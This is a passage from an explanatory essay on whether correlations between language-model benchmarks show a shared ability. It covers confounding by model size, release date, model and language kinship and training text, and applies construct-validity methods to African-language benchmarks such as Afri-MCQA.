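The platform's tasks also don't cover images, and the English studies give little guidance on how visual ability relates to general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on picture puzzles in which models find the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from -0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But if the ability to interpret images varies separately from general ability, Afri-MCQA could correlate weakly with text benchmarks even if its questions required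 no cultural knowledge. Asking the same models simple, culturally neutral questions about images, in the same African languages, would help to separate the effects of visual ability and cultural knowledge.

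## Model size, release date and kinship as causes of correlation

Differences in model size and release date can produce a strong correlation across models even without a shared ability. Larger models usually do better at most tasks, and so do newer ones. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged six to twelve, reading and arithmetic scores correlate because older pupils are better at both.

Suppose eight models take a reading test and a test of facts. The four small models have reading and facts scores of (35, 35), (35, 45), (45, 35) and (45, 45), so the two scores are uncorrelated among them. The four large models have the same pattern, with every score 30 points higher. Across all eight models, the correlation r is 0.90 (1,800/2,000).

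Size is a confounder here, a variable that affects both scores and so makes them correlate. A partial correlation estimates what would remain without it. For each benchmark, the researcher predicts the scores from size with a straight line and keeps the part that the line misses, then correlates the two sets of leftovers. With s for size, this works out as

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

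If model size were the only reason two tests correlated, their correlation would be $r_{xs}r_{ys}$, the product of each test's correlation with size. In the example, each test correlates with size at 0.949, so the product is 0.949 × 0.949 = 0.90. This equals the correlation between the two tests, so the partial correlation is zero.

The formula removes a confounder only to the extent that the researcher has measured it. If published size correlated at 0.9 with whatever makes large models better, each test would correlate with published size at 0.854. The partial correlation would then be (0.90 - 0.73) / (1 - 0.73) ≈ 0.63, although the two tests would still have nothing in common except size. Parameter count is an imperfect measure in this way because two models with the same number of parameters can be trained very differently.

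### Parameter count on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Ryan Kearns looked for this effect in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, on 19 tasks from a collection of puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, Kearns fitted a scaling law, here an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. The average Spearman correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the raw scores and 0.48 after subtracting the scores the curves predicted.

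Size accounts for more of the correlation than the 0.16 drop from 0.64 to 0.48, because removing size also removes some of the variation in each score, which makes the remaining correlation larger. If size accounts for a share R of the variation on both tasks, the raw correlation is R + (1 - R) × 0.48. This equals 0.64 when R is about 0.31, so size would contribute 0.31 of the 0.64, or nearly half. This is a rough calculation for a typical pair of tasks. Across the 19 tasks, parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation.

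In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and extends the criticism to the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor may also be a proxy for size, since it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

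The dominant factor in Kearns's analysis disappeared because Kearns transformed the scores to spread out differences near chance level and near 100%. With this transformation alone, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding model size to the analysis made almost no difference, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns's prediction test also suggests that the scores share more than parameter count. Kearns held out one task at a time and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on it. Parameter count alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. Two methods that used the models' scores on the other tasks gave 1.16 and 1.47, a difference that was not significant. The other scores could not have helped so much if parameter count were all they shared with the held-out task. They may still reflect another confounder, such as the amount or quality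 of training data.

### Release date among newer models

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date in place of size. Zhu took the scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. The main analysis uses only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

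In Zhu's factor analysis, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained half of the differences between models on this factor. Zhu then removed the straight-line trend over time from every benchmark, which amounts to taking partial correlations for all pairs, and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

With a 95% interval from -5.3 to 32.7 points, the fall could be nothing or could be very large. It also varied with the choice of data:

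| Analysis | First factor's share before adjustment | Fall after adjusting for date |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 74.5% | 14.9 points |
| 89 models, one configuration each | 90.2% | 24.1 points |
| 58 configurations with known training compute | not given | 16.5 points |
| 96 configurations, ranks instead of scores | 94.5% | not given |

Going from 96 rows to 89 raised the first factor's share by more than the date adjustment lowered it, and so did replacing scores with ranks. The share is evidently too unstable to show how much of a general factor is due to time. Zhu had set the threshold for a substantial fall at 15 points in advance, partly because of misreading Kearns's 72% and 41% as the shares before and after a correction for size. Zhu corrected the reading but kept the threshold, and reported the result as a failure.

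Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after the adjustment, but a prediction test slightly favored three. Zhu held out each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement in squared error was small, at 0.037, but its interval of 0.019 to 0.055 excludes zero. Release date and information about model size alone explained 46%.

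The gain appeared with two linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks. The tree methods also generally fitted these data less well, so the linear results probably deserve more weight. The linear results suggest that the benchmarks contain some structure that a single number does not capture, even though the usual rule for counting factors does not detect it.

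Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. Someone choosing between current models can avoid much of this problem by comparing models released at about the same time. But differences between eras can't fully explain the high correlations, because the average correlation was 0.90 among the eight models in Krakauer's data from March 2023 to March 2024.

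### Whether to adjust at all

A low partial correlation doesn't rule out a single ability. In the same eight models, size could exactly determine one general ability, at 40 for every small model and 70 for every large one. If each test measured that ability with an independent error of five points up or down, the scores would be the same as before, with a correlation of 0.90 and a partial correlation of zero. Adjusting for size would remove the ability itself and leave only the errors.

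The main objection to treating size or date as a nuisance is that developers build larger models to get more capable ones, so a general ability that grew with size would look just like a proxy for size. Zhu accepts that the part of the scores that follows release date "contains real progress". Kearns treats size as a cause of capabilities but says the analysis cannot establish causes. Ilić and Gignac take the variation shared by moderately different tasks as a sign of a general capability, and a link with parameter count doesn't contradict that interpretation.

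The correlation adjusted for model size is useful for choosing between two models of similar size, while the raw correlation shows whether models that score higher on one benchmark generally score higher on another. Neither shows whether one ability grows with size or two abilities grow with it separately.

### Related models

Size explains little of the difference between the small models in the Afri-MCQA study. On the native-language questions, Gemma 3 27B averaged 43.6% and Gemma 3 12B averaged 43.4%, although the larger model has more than twice as many parameters. The two Qwen models were equally close to each other, but the two families were about 12 points apart. Models from the same developer usually share much of their training data and methods, so they tend to succeed and fail together.

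The second model from a family therefore adds less evidence than a model from a new one. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would give equally precise results. For n models in families of m, testing whether two benchmarks correlate at all, it is roughly

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c_x c_y}$$

where $c_x$ is the correlation between relatives' scores on the first benchmark and $c_y$ is the same for the second. If relatives are no more alike than strangers on either benchmark, the denominator is 1 and every model counts in full. If they are identical on both, each family counts once.

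The Open LLM Leaderboard has 64 distinct architectures, or designs, so Kearns's sample of 4,395 models averages about 69 per architecture. If models with the same architecture correlated at 0.5 on both tasks, the sample would carry as much information as about 245 unrelated models, or about 99 if they correlated at 0.8. These figures are for groups of equal size, and a few very large groups would lower them. Even so, a correlation of 0.64 over 245 unrelated models has a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.71, so a strong correlation in a sample this large stays fairly precise despite kinship.

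Kinship does much more harm when there are only five models. Tonja and colleagues chose two Gemma models, two Qwen models and Gemini, partly to compare sizes within a family. With families of unequal size, the effective number of models becomes 25 / (5 + 4$c_x c_y$). If relatives correlate at 0.9 on both benchmarks, that is about three, too few for a confidence interval. The effective number may be even lower, because Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

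Two remedies are to drop near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did, or to resample whole families in the bootstrap, so that the two Qwen models are included or left out together. With only three families, resampling mainly exposes the problem. For AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, leaving out either the Gemma or the Qwen family gives r above 0.99, because Gemini then dominates the result even more. Such checks can be reassuring in a larger sample. When Zhu repeated the prediction test with one row per model, the gain from using three factors was 0.038, almost the same as before.

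### Related languages

The same difficulty affects correlations across languages. In 1889, Francis Galton pointed out that societies being compared may share a custom because they inherited it or learned it from each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains why this problem, now known as Galton's problem, also applies to languages. Two languages may share a feature because they have a common ancestor or because their speakers have long been in contact, so they don't count as two independent cases.

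Seven of the 15 Afri-MCQA languages are Bantu, including four of the ten that it shares with AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU: Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Sesotho and Zulu. Tonja and colleagues place Igbo, Twi and Yoruba in another branch of the same family, Niger-Congo. Amharic, Hausa and Oromo belong to three separate branches of Afro-Asiatic. A model that has learned a lot of Zulu may do better in Sesotho as a result, which would make scores in the two languages correlate.

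If scores for languages in the same branch correlated at 0.5 on both benchmarks, the ten languages would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. At 0.8, they would provide as much as four or five. The published scores allow a rough check of this correlation for Afri-MCQA. Of the ten languages, Gemma 3n 4B scored highest in Kinyarwanda, at 53.2%, and almost lowest in Sesotho, at 36.3%, although both are Bantu. Across all pairs of languages within a branch, the model's scores are close to uncorrelated.

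The formula multiplies $c_x$ by $c_y$, so a value near zero on one benchmark keeps the effective number near ten. Kinship therefore probably has little effect on the correlations with Afri-MCQA, at least for this model. It could matter more for the correlation between the two controls, because they use the same questions in every language, so differences in difficulty don't hide similarities between related languages.

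Choosing one language from each family would not fully solve the problem. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) points out that languages from different families can still be similar in structure. Questions in languages from different families can also be about the same country. The Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba questions are all about Nigeria, and the Amharic and Oromo questions are both about Ethiopia, so a model with good knowledge of either country has an advantage in more than one language.

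Linguists and biologists first tried to choose balanced samples. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), biologists then adopted methods that keep all the cases and use the family tree to estimate how similar relatives should be. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) uses one such method, a version of Pearson's correlation. Since nobody knows the exact tree, the study repeats the calculation for 1,000 likely trees. The method would suit a benchmark with a hundred languages better than a benchmark with ten languages, four of them from the same branch.

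### Training text across languages

A single model has the same size and release date for every language, so neither can explain why its scores on two benchmarks correlate across languages. The amount of training text in each language is the likelier confounder, because it may raise both scores separately.

GPT-4o's scores in the five languages of the first worked example, which correlate at 0.83, show how much this could matter. The logarithm of the amount of web text that Adelani and colleagues list for each language correlates at 0.965 with the AfriXNLI scores and at 0.881 with the AfriMMLU scores. The partial correlation is therefore

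$$\frac{0.827 - 0.965 \times 0.881}{\sqrt{(1-0.965^2)(1-0.881^2)}} \approx -0.19$$

Web text alone would produce a correlation of 0.85, slightly more than the 0.83 observed. But adjusting for a variable uses up one case, so the standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√(5 - 4) = 1, and the 95% interval for the adjusted correlation runs from -0.97 to 0.94. Web text could therefore account for the whole correlation, but the interval is too wide to show that it does.

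The objection to adjusting for size also applies to adjusting for the amount of training text, perhaps more strongly. Models learn a language by training on text in it, so if AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU are meant to measure how well a model understands each language, removing the effect of text removes much of that understanding from the scores. The adjustment makes sense only for a narrower question, such as whether a model that is unusually good at inference in a language, given how much text it was trained on, is also unusually good at exam questions.

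The two controls may depend on text to different degrees. Tonja and colleagues suggest that a shortage of text affects inference more than factual recall, because the Qwen models lost the most accuracy on AfriXNLI. Afri-MCQA may depend on different text from either control. Much of a model's information about Lesotho could come from English pages, in which case the amount of Sesotho text in its training data would affect how well it processes the questions but not how much information it has about the country. Two benchmarks that rely on different sources of text could easily rank the languages differently. To test this, researchers would need to know how much text each model was trained on in each language and about each country, which developers rarely publish.

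### Correlation without a single ability

Even without the effects of size, date, kinship and text, the remaining correlation would not have to come from one ability. People's scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and psychologists have proposed explanations other than a general intelligence that causes the scores. Krakauer mentions two of these alternatives.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the first in 1916. In this model, the mind consists of many small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If every bond varies equally from person to person and a score is the sum of the bonds that a test uses, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the number of bonds in each test.

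With 100 bonds, take test A that uses 81, test B that uses 64 and test C that uses 25. On average, random selections for A and B share 81 × 64 / 100 = 51.84 bonds, so

$$r_{AB} = \frac{51.84}{\sqrt{81 \times 64}} = \frac{51.84}{72} = 0.72$$

The same calculation gives 0.45 for A and C and 0.40 for B and C. A single common factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 produces exactly these correlations, because each loading is the square root of the share of bonds its test uses. A fourth test would not help distinguish the two explanations, since random overlap also makes the three products of correlations equal on average.

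For language models, the bonds might be small skills such as following the prompt, answering with a single letter, recognising common Yoruba words or comparing two numbers. AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU would share many of these skills. Afri-MCQA would share some of them and also require skills for interpreting images. Its weaker correlation with the controls would then reflect a smaller overlap in skills, and explaining it would not require separate abilities for language and culture.

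Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the second explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their theory, abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more facts, and knowing more facts makes the next book easier to read. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one settles at its own independent level plus half the final level of the other. Four models with unrelated independent levels would end up as follows:

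| Model | Reading, independent | Facts, independent | Reading, final | Facts, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The independent levels have a correlation of zero, but the final levels have a correlation of 0.80. In general, if each ability gains a fraction k of the other's final level, the correlation is 2k / (1 + k²), so even k = 0.2 gives 0.38 without any general ability in the calculation.

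Mutualism could also occur in a language model, because one training run teaches it grammar, facts and reasoning together, and progress in one may speed up the others. Scores from several points during training would help to test this. If mutualism is right, models that begin with unrelated strengths should show weak correlations between tests early in training and stronger ones later. Each correlation would have to be calculated across models at the same stage of training, since otherwise the amount of training would be a confounder, as size is.

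## What construct validity asks of a correlation

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what evidence a personality or intelligence test needs before its scores count as a measure of an ability or trait. Benchmark researchers have recently adopted their methods.

### Constructs and the evidence for them

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity matters when a tester treats a score as a measure of such an attribute and has no direct measurement to check the score against.

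In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says that the test measures anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The case for anxiety is stronger if the test also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Each result checks a prediction from a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of linked predictions a nomological network.

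A network for AfriXNLI might include the predictions that its scores rise when a model trains on more text in a language, correlate with reading comprehension scores, and correlate only weakly with arithmetic scores. The correlation between AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU scores tests one predicted relationship in the network.

If a correlation is lower than the theory predicts, the problem may be with either test or with the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone can't show which. All three problems are possible for AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA. The Qwen models' AfriXNLI scores are close to chance, the Afri-MCQA question sets differ in difficulty, and judging two sentences may take a different kind of understanding from reading a short question about a photograph.

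### Whether correlations can establish validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this definition, researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

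A quantity can correlate strongly with scores on an inference test without measuring inference. In the five languages of the first worked example, GPT-4o's AfriXNLI scores correlate more strongly with the amount of web text in each language than with the model's AfriMMLU scores. But the amount of text can't measure GPT-4o's skill at inference, because that skill has no effect on how much Hausa text, for example, is on the web.

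Cronbach and Meehl would not accept the text collection as a test either, because it doesn't fit other relations in the network. Its size is the same for every model, so it can't predict that Gemini will do better than Qwen. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended evidence other than correlations, such as experiments and watching people work through a test. In one study of this kind, a Navy aptitude test turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

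The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Borsboom and colleagues define what makes a test valid, while Cronbach and Meehl describe how to gather evidence for validity. But they do disagree about cases where no single attribute causes the scores. If Thomson's theory of many small bonds is right, no general ability exists to cause a model's scores, and on Borsboom and colleagues' causal view no test can be a valid measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl allow a construct to be little more than a summary of behaviours that go together, so they could still treat general ability as a useful construct.

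Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* defends Cronbach and Meehl's programme but objects that few researchers carry it out, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that validity should cover the social consequences of using a score as well as its meaning. On that view, a decision to stop testing models in Twi because of a benchmark correlation would raise a question of validity if it left Twi speakers with worse systems. Under the causal definition, that harm is a separate question from validity.

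### Testing one construct in several ways

Cronbach and Meehl's network is hard to turn into a procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed more concrete criteria in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct correlate even when they use different methods, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs do not correlate too highly.

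The second requirement is necessary because every score depends partly on the method. A method effect is agreement between tests that comes from a shared format or scoring rather than a shared construct. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably rating how much they liked each child.

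To expose such effects, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske look for four things in it:

1. Tests of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They are also higher than the ones between tests of different traits by the same method.
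4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Most published studies had only part of the table, which can mislead. In one set of interviews, people's attitudes towards their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, as if both reflected a general attitude to authority. The researchers had also measured attitudes to the boss with a checklist, and those scores correlated at -0.10 with the interview scores for the same attitude.

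Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the method's original criteria use noisy correlations and include no significance tests. Statistical models with separate factors for traits and methods should fix this, but they often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data built to suit them. Marsh and colleagues instead use several indicators for each combination of trait and method to remove the noise, then test the criteria formally. Their example uses data from 18,047 people, a far larger sample than ten languages.

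### The matrix for the three African benchmarks

The argument about Afri-MCQA involves two constructs, language understanding and cultural knowledge, and two methods, text alone and text with an image. The three benchmarks fit into the matrix as follows:

| | Text alone | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | AfriXNLI, AfriMMLU | No test |
| Cultural knowledge | No test | Afri-MCQA |

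The tests don't fit this grouping exactly, since AfriMMLU also tests school knowledge and Afri-MCQA also requires the model to read the language. Under the grouping, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU share the same construct and method, and Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between similar tests of one trait as closer to reliability than to validity. Afri-MCQA shares neither construct nor method with the other two. Tonja and colleagues therefore compared the kind of correlation that should be highest with the kind that should be lowest, and almost any theory would predict the gap they found.

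Afri-MCQA differs from the controls in a third way, because each country has its own questions. The table below uses made-up correlations to show what we would expect to see if each of the three differences were the only one that mattered. It assumes that the missing language test would use translated questions and that new writers in each country would write the missing culture test.

| Pair of tests | Cultural knowledge is separate | Image skills are separate | Each country's question set is different |
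|---|---|---|---|
| Language by text, language by image | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Language by text, culture by text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Culture by text, culture by image | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Language by text, culture by image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three explanations predict the same low correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA (the last row), so only the other three rows can distinguish between the explanations.

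Filling the empty cells would take two new tests. To test culture without images, writers could name or describe the pictured object in the question, so "What ingredient gives this soup its colour?" would name the soup. Deleting the photographs would not work, because Tonja and colleagues told writers that the image must be needed to answer. Running the questions without photographs would still be a useful check, since any accuracy above chance would show that some questions don't test vision.

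To test models on images without cultural content, researchers could use the same ordinary photographs for every language and translate questions such as "How many chairs are there?" into each one. Differences between the Twi and Zulu scores, for example, could not then come from one country having harder questions.

Distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 46 languages using Meng and colleagues' test, if the third correlation is also 0.3. But the new tests would help even with ten languages, because a model's accuracy on them is informative without any correlation. For example, a model that answers the chair questions in Twi but fails written questions about Ghanaian food probably lacks knowledge of Ghana.

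An experiment in *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the missing text-based test of culture. It used Winogrande, in which a model chooses the name or word that completes a sentence. Native speakers judged whether each translated sentence would seem strange, incoherent or disrespectful to a typical speaker. Across 11 African languages, GPT-4o scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the sentences that seemed normal than on the others. Some of those sentences may be easier, so Alhanai and colleagues subtracted the difference for the same sentences in English, which left 3.0 points.

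This method varies the cultural fit while keeping the language and format fixed, but the result is weak. The adjusted difference ranged from -2.3 points in Igbo to 15.6 in Sepedi and was positive in only seven of the 11 languages, which could easily happen by chance. Handling an odd sentence about a song is also different from knowing how people in Ghana cook a soup.

### How question format affects Gemini's scores

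Tonja and colleagues' data contain enough scores to fill a small matrix. They asked Gemini the same Afri-MCQA questions in English and in the African language, with and without answer options. In the matrix, the language of the question stands in for the trait, and the format is the method. The figures are new Spearman correlations over 13 languages, excluding Zulu and Sesotho because their multiple-choice scores are doubtful.

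| | Options, English | Options, native | No options, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, native | 0.84 | | |
| No options, English | 0.28 | 0.17 | |
| No options, native | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Changing the question format alters which countries' questions Gemini scores well on much more than changing the language does. Its native-language scores with answer options correlate at 0.84 with its English scores with options, but at only 0.28 with its native-language scores without options. The difference between these correlations has a p-value of about 0.02 by Meng and colleagues' test.

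Without answer options, Amharic ranks first of the 13 languages, whether the questions are in Amharic or English. With options, it ranks eighth in Amharic and eleventh in English. The Amharic set may have unusually tempting wrong options, or short factual answers that the judging model can easily recognise. Hausa shows the opposite pattern, ranking fourth with options and last without them. Reading the questions aloud also changes the ranking, as Gemini's written and spoken multiple-choice scores in the native languages correlate at 0.30.

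Cronbach and Meehl calculate that if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, suppose Gemini's score on the English questions about Ghana is independent of how well it reads Twi, and likewise for the other countries. The correlation of 0.84 then means that at least 71% of the variation in its native-language ranking has nothing to do with reading those languages.

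The assumption may be wrong, because languages with a lot of web text may be spoken in countries that the English web also covers well. Still, the result suggests that language has little effect on Gemini's native-language ranking, which would help to explain the ranking's weak correlations with the controls.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Nobody has built a full matrix for African languages, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to English benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks tested four capabilities, including reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, and 39 tested seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They then correlated the models' rankings for every pair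 of benchmarks.

The main analysis uses 48 benchmarks. It excludes four others on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers. On those last four, the model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the rankings in HELM's published results, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. This is a rough check because only three models appeared in both datasets.

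The capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but mostly lacked discriminant validity. Reasoning benchmarks correlated well with each other, but often just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Of the four capabilities, only summarisation was distinct from the others. Many safety benchmarks lacked convergent validity. Two tests of bias, for instance, could have a near-zero or negative correlation. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated things.

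They checked the capability result using individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, one statistical model gave every language model a single ability score, and another gave it a separate score for each benchmark. Predictions were compared by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer is ranked above a random wrong one. Separate scores raised AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark therefore looked no more distinct than two reasoning benchmarks.

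The method can detect a real distinction. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmless requests. Using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062.

In one part of their study, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did. They used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts had tests in more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a set text, and free answers that another model judged. When they used shared format and shared concept together to predict how strongly each pair correlated, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

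The relative sizes of the format and concept coefficients depend on how one groups the formats. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between judged answers and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to -0.058. Both groupings support a method effect, but neither gives a reliable ratio of format to concept.

*BenchBrowser* has a similar example involving cultural knowledge. The models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom at completing passages on the subject. The two sets also differed in content, so format may not be the only cause.

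In the 2026 comparison, the model chose from fixed answers on all three African benchmarks. A difference in scoring therefore can't explain the low correlations with Afri-MCQA, although its images could. The shared format may have raised all the correlations.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether some benchmarks were mislabeled. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", but a model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than a bias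 test.

This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. But the test is weak, because the other bias benchmarks hardly agree with each other, so BBQ could not have matched them all. The strongest support is that a model can get a BBQ item wrong without being biased.

A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests, by 0.14. Desai and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing a high correlation in the same data, so its p-value of 0.002 is too low. They had a reason to make the BBQ comparison beforehand, because Burnell and colleagues had already linked BBQ to reasoning.

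The strong general factor in English benchmarks could also explain the capability results. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the factor in future work. They did check for changes over time and found similar results for the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 later ones.

The method effect also limits Kearns's suggestion, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that many imperfect mathematics benchmarks could together give a good estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. Averaging cancels errors that differ from test to test, but if all the tests are multiple choice, skill at multiple choice still affects the average, no matter how many tests are added.

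### How often benchmark papers give evidence of validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Far fewer used the methods that a correlation requires:

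| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). By these standards, Tonja and colleagues did more than most.

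Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting for them. For example, if a reasoning test depends on certain facts, the researcher should first check whether the model knows them. For Afri-MCQA, that would mean testing whether a model can read the question and recognise the object before counting a wrong answer as a gap in cultural knowledge.

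### Changing a model to see which scores move

Experiments can provide evidence that correlations cannot. Cronbach and Meehl describe brain surgery patients who did worse on a maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, which suggested that the maze test measured something separate. They also discuss coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test probably measures something real, but if only the score rises, the pupil has learned how to take the test.

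With a language model, the researcher can choose the coaching. Copies of one model could each train on a different kind of text, and the scores would then show which abilities each benchmark depends on. For Twi and the Ghanaian questions, the expected results are as follows:

| Added training text | AfriXNLI in Twi | Afri-MCQA in Twi | Same Afri-MCQA questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi text on subjects unrelated to Ghana | Rises | Rises if reading Twi is the obstacle | No change |
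| English text about life in Ghana | No change | Rises if knowledge is the obstacle | Rises |
| The same amount of unrelated English text | No change | No change | No change |

The third copy shows how much scores change with any extra training. Testing every copy in Luganda too would show whether the gains are specific to Twi. At 40% accuracy on 500 questions, two independent scores must differ by about six points for the difference to be significant. The threshold is lower when both copies answer the same questions.

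The closest experiment in African languages comes from Alhanai and colleagues, who trained over 400 versions of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. They used either Winogrande or the college-medicine section of MMLU, in one language at a time, and tested each version on four benchmarks. The average gains in the language of training, over 11 languages, were as follows:

| Tested on | Gain after training on college medicine | Gain after training on Winogrande |
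|---|---|---|
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 17.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 9.4 points | 6.4 points |
| MMLU virology | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Winogrande | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

The gains depended heavily on how closely the training matched the test. Training on medical questions helped most with clinical knowledge and hardly at all with Winogrande, where the model had started at chance level. If the training had mainly improved the model's command of the language, all four scores should have risen, though by different amounts depending on how much each test relies on language.

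The training raised scores by 5.6 points in the language used and by an average of 2.9 points in other languages, so about half of the gain was not specific to the language. The college-medicine section has only about 200 questions, too few to teach a model much of any language. Much of the gain may come from learning how to answer such questions, which is the kind of coaching that Cronbach and Meehl warn about. The 9.4-point gain in reading comprehension is harder to explain this way, although the reading test, Belebele, is also multiple choice.

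Training on ordinary text would be a better test of language ability than training on exam questions. The further training in *AfriqueLLM* covered several languages together, so it can't show the effect of training on more Twi alone.

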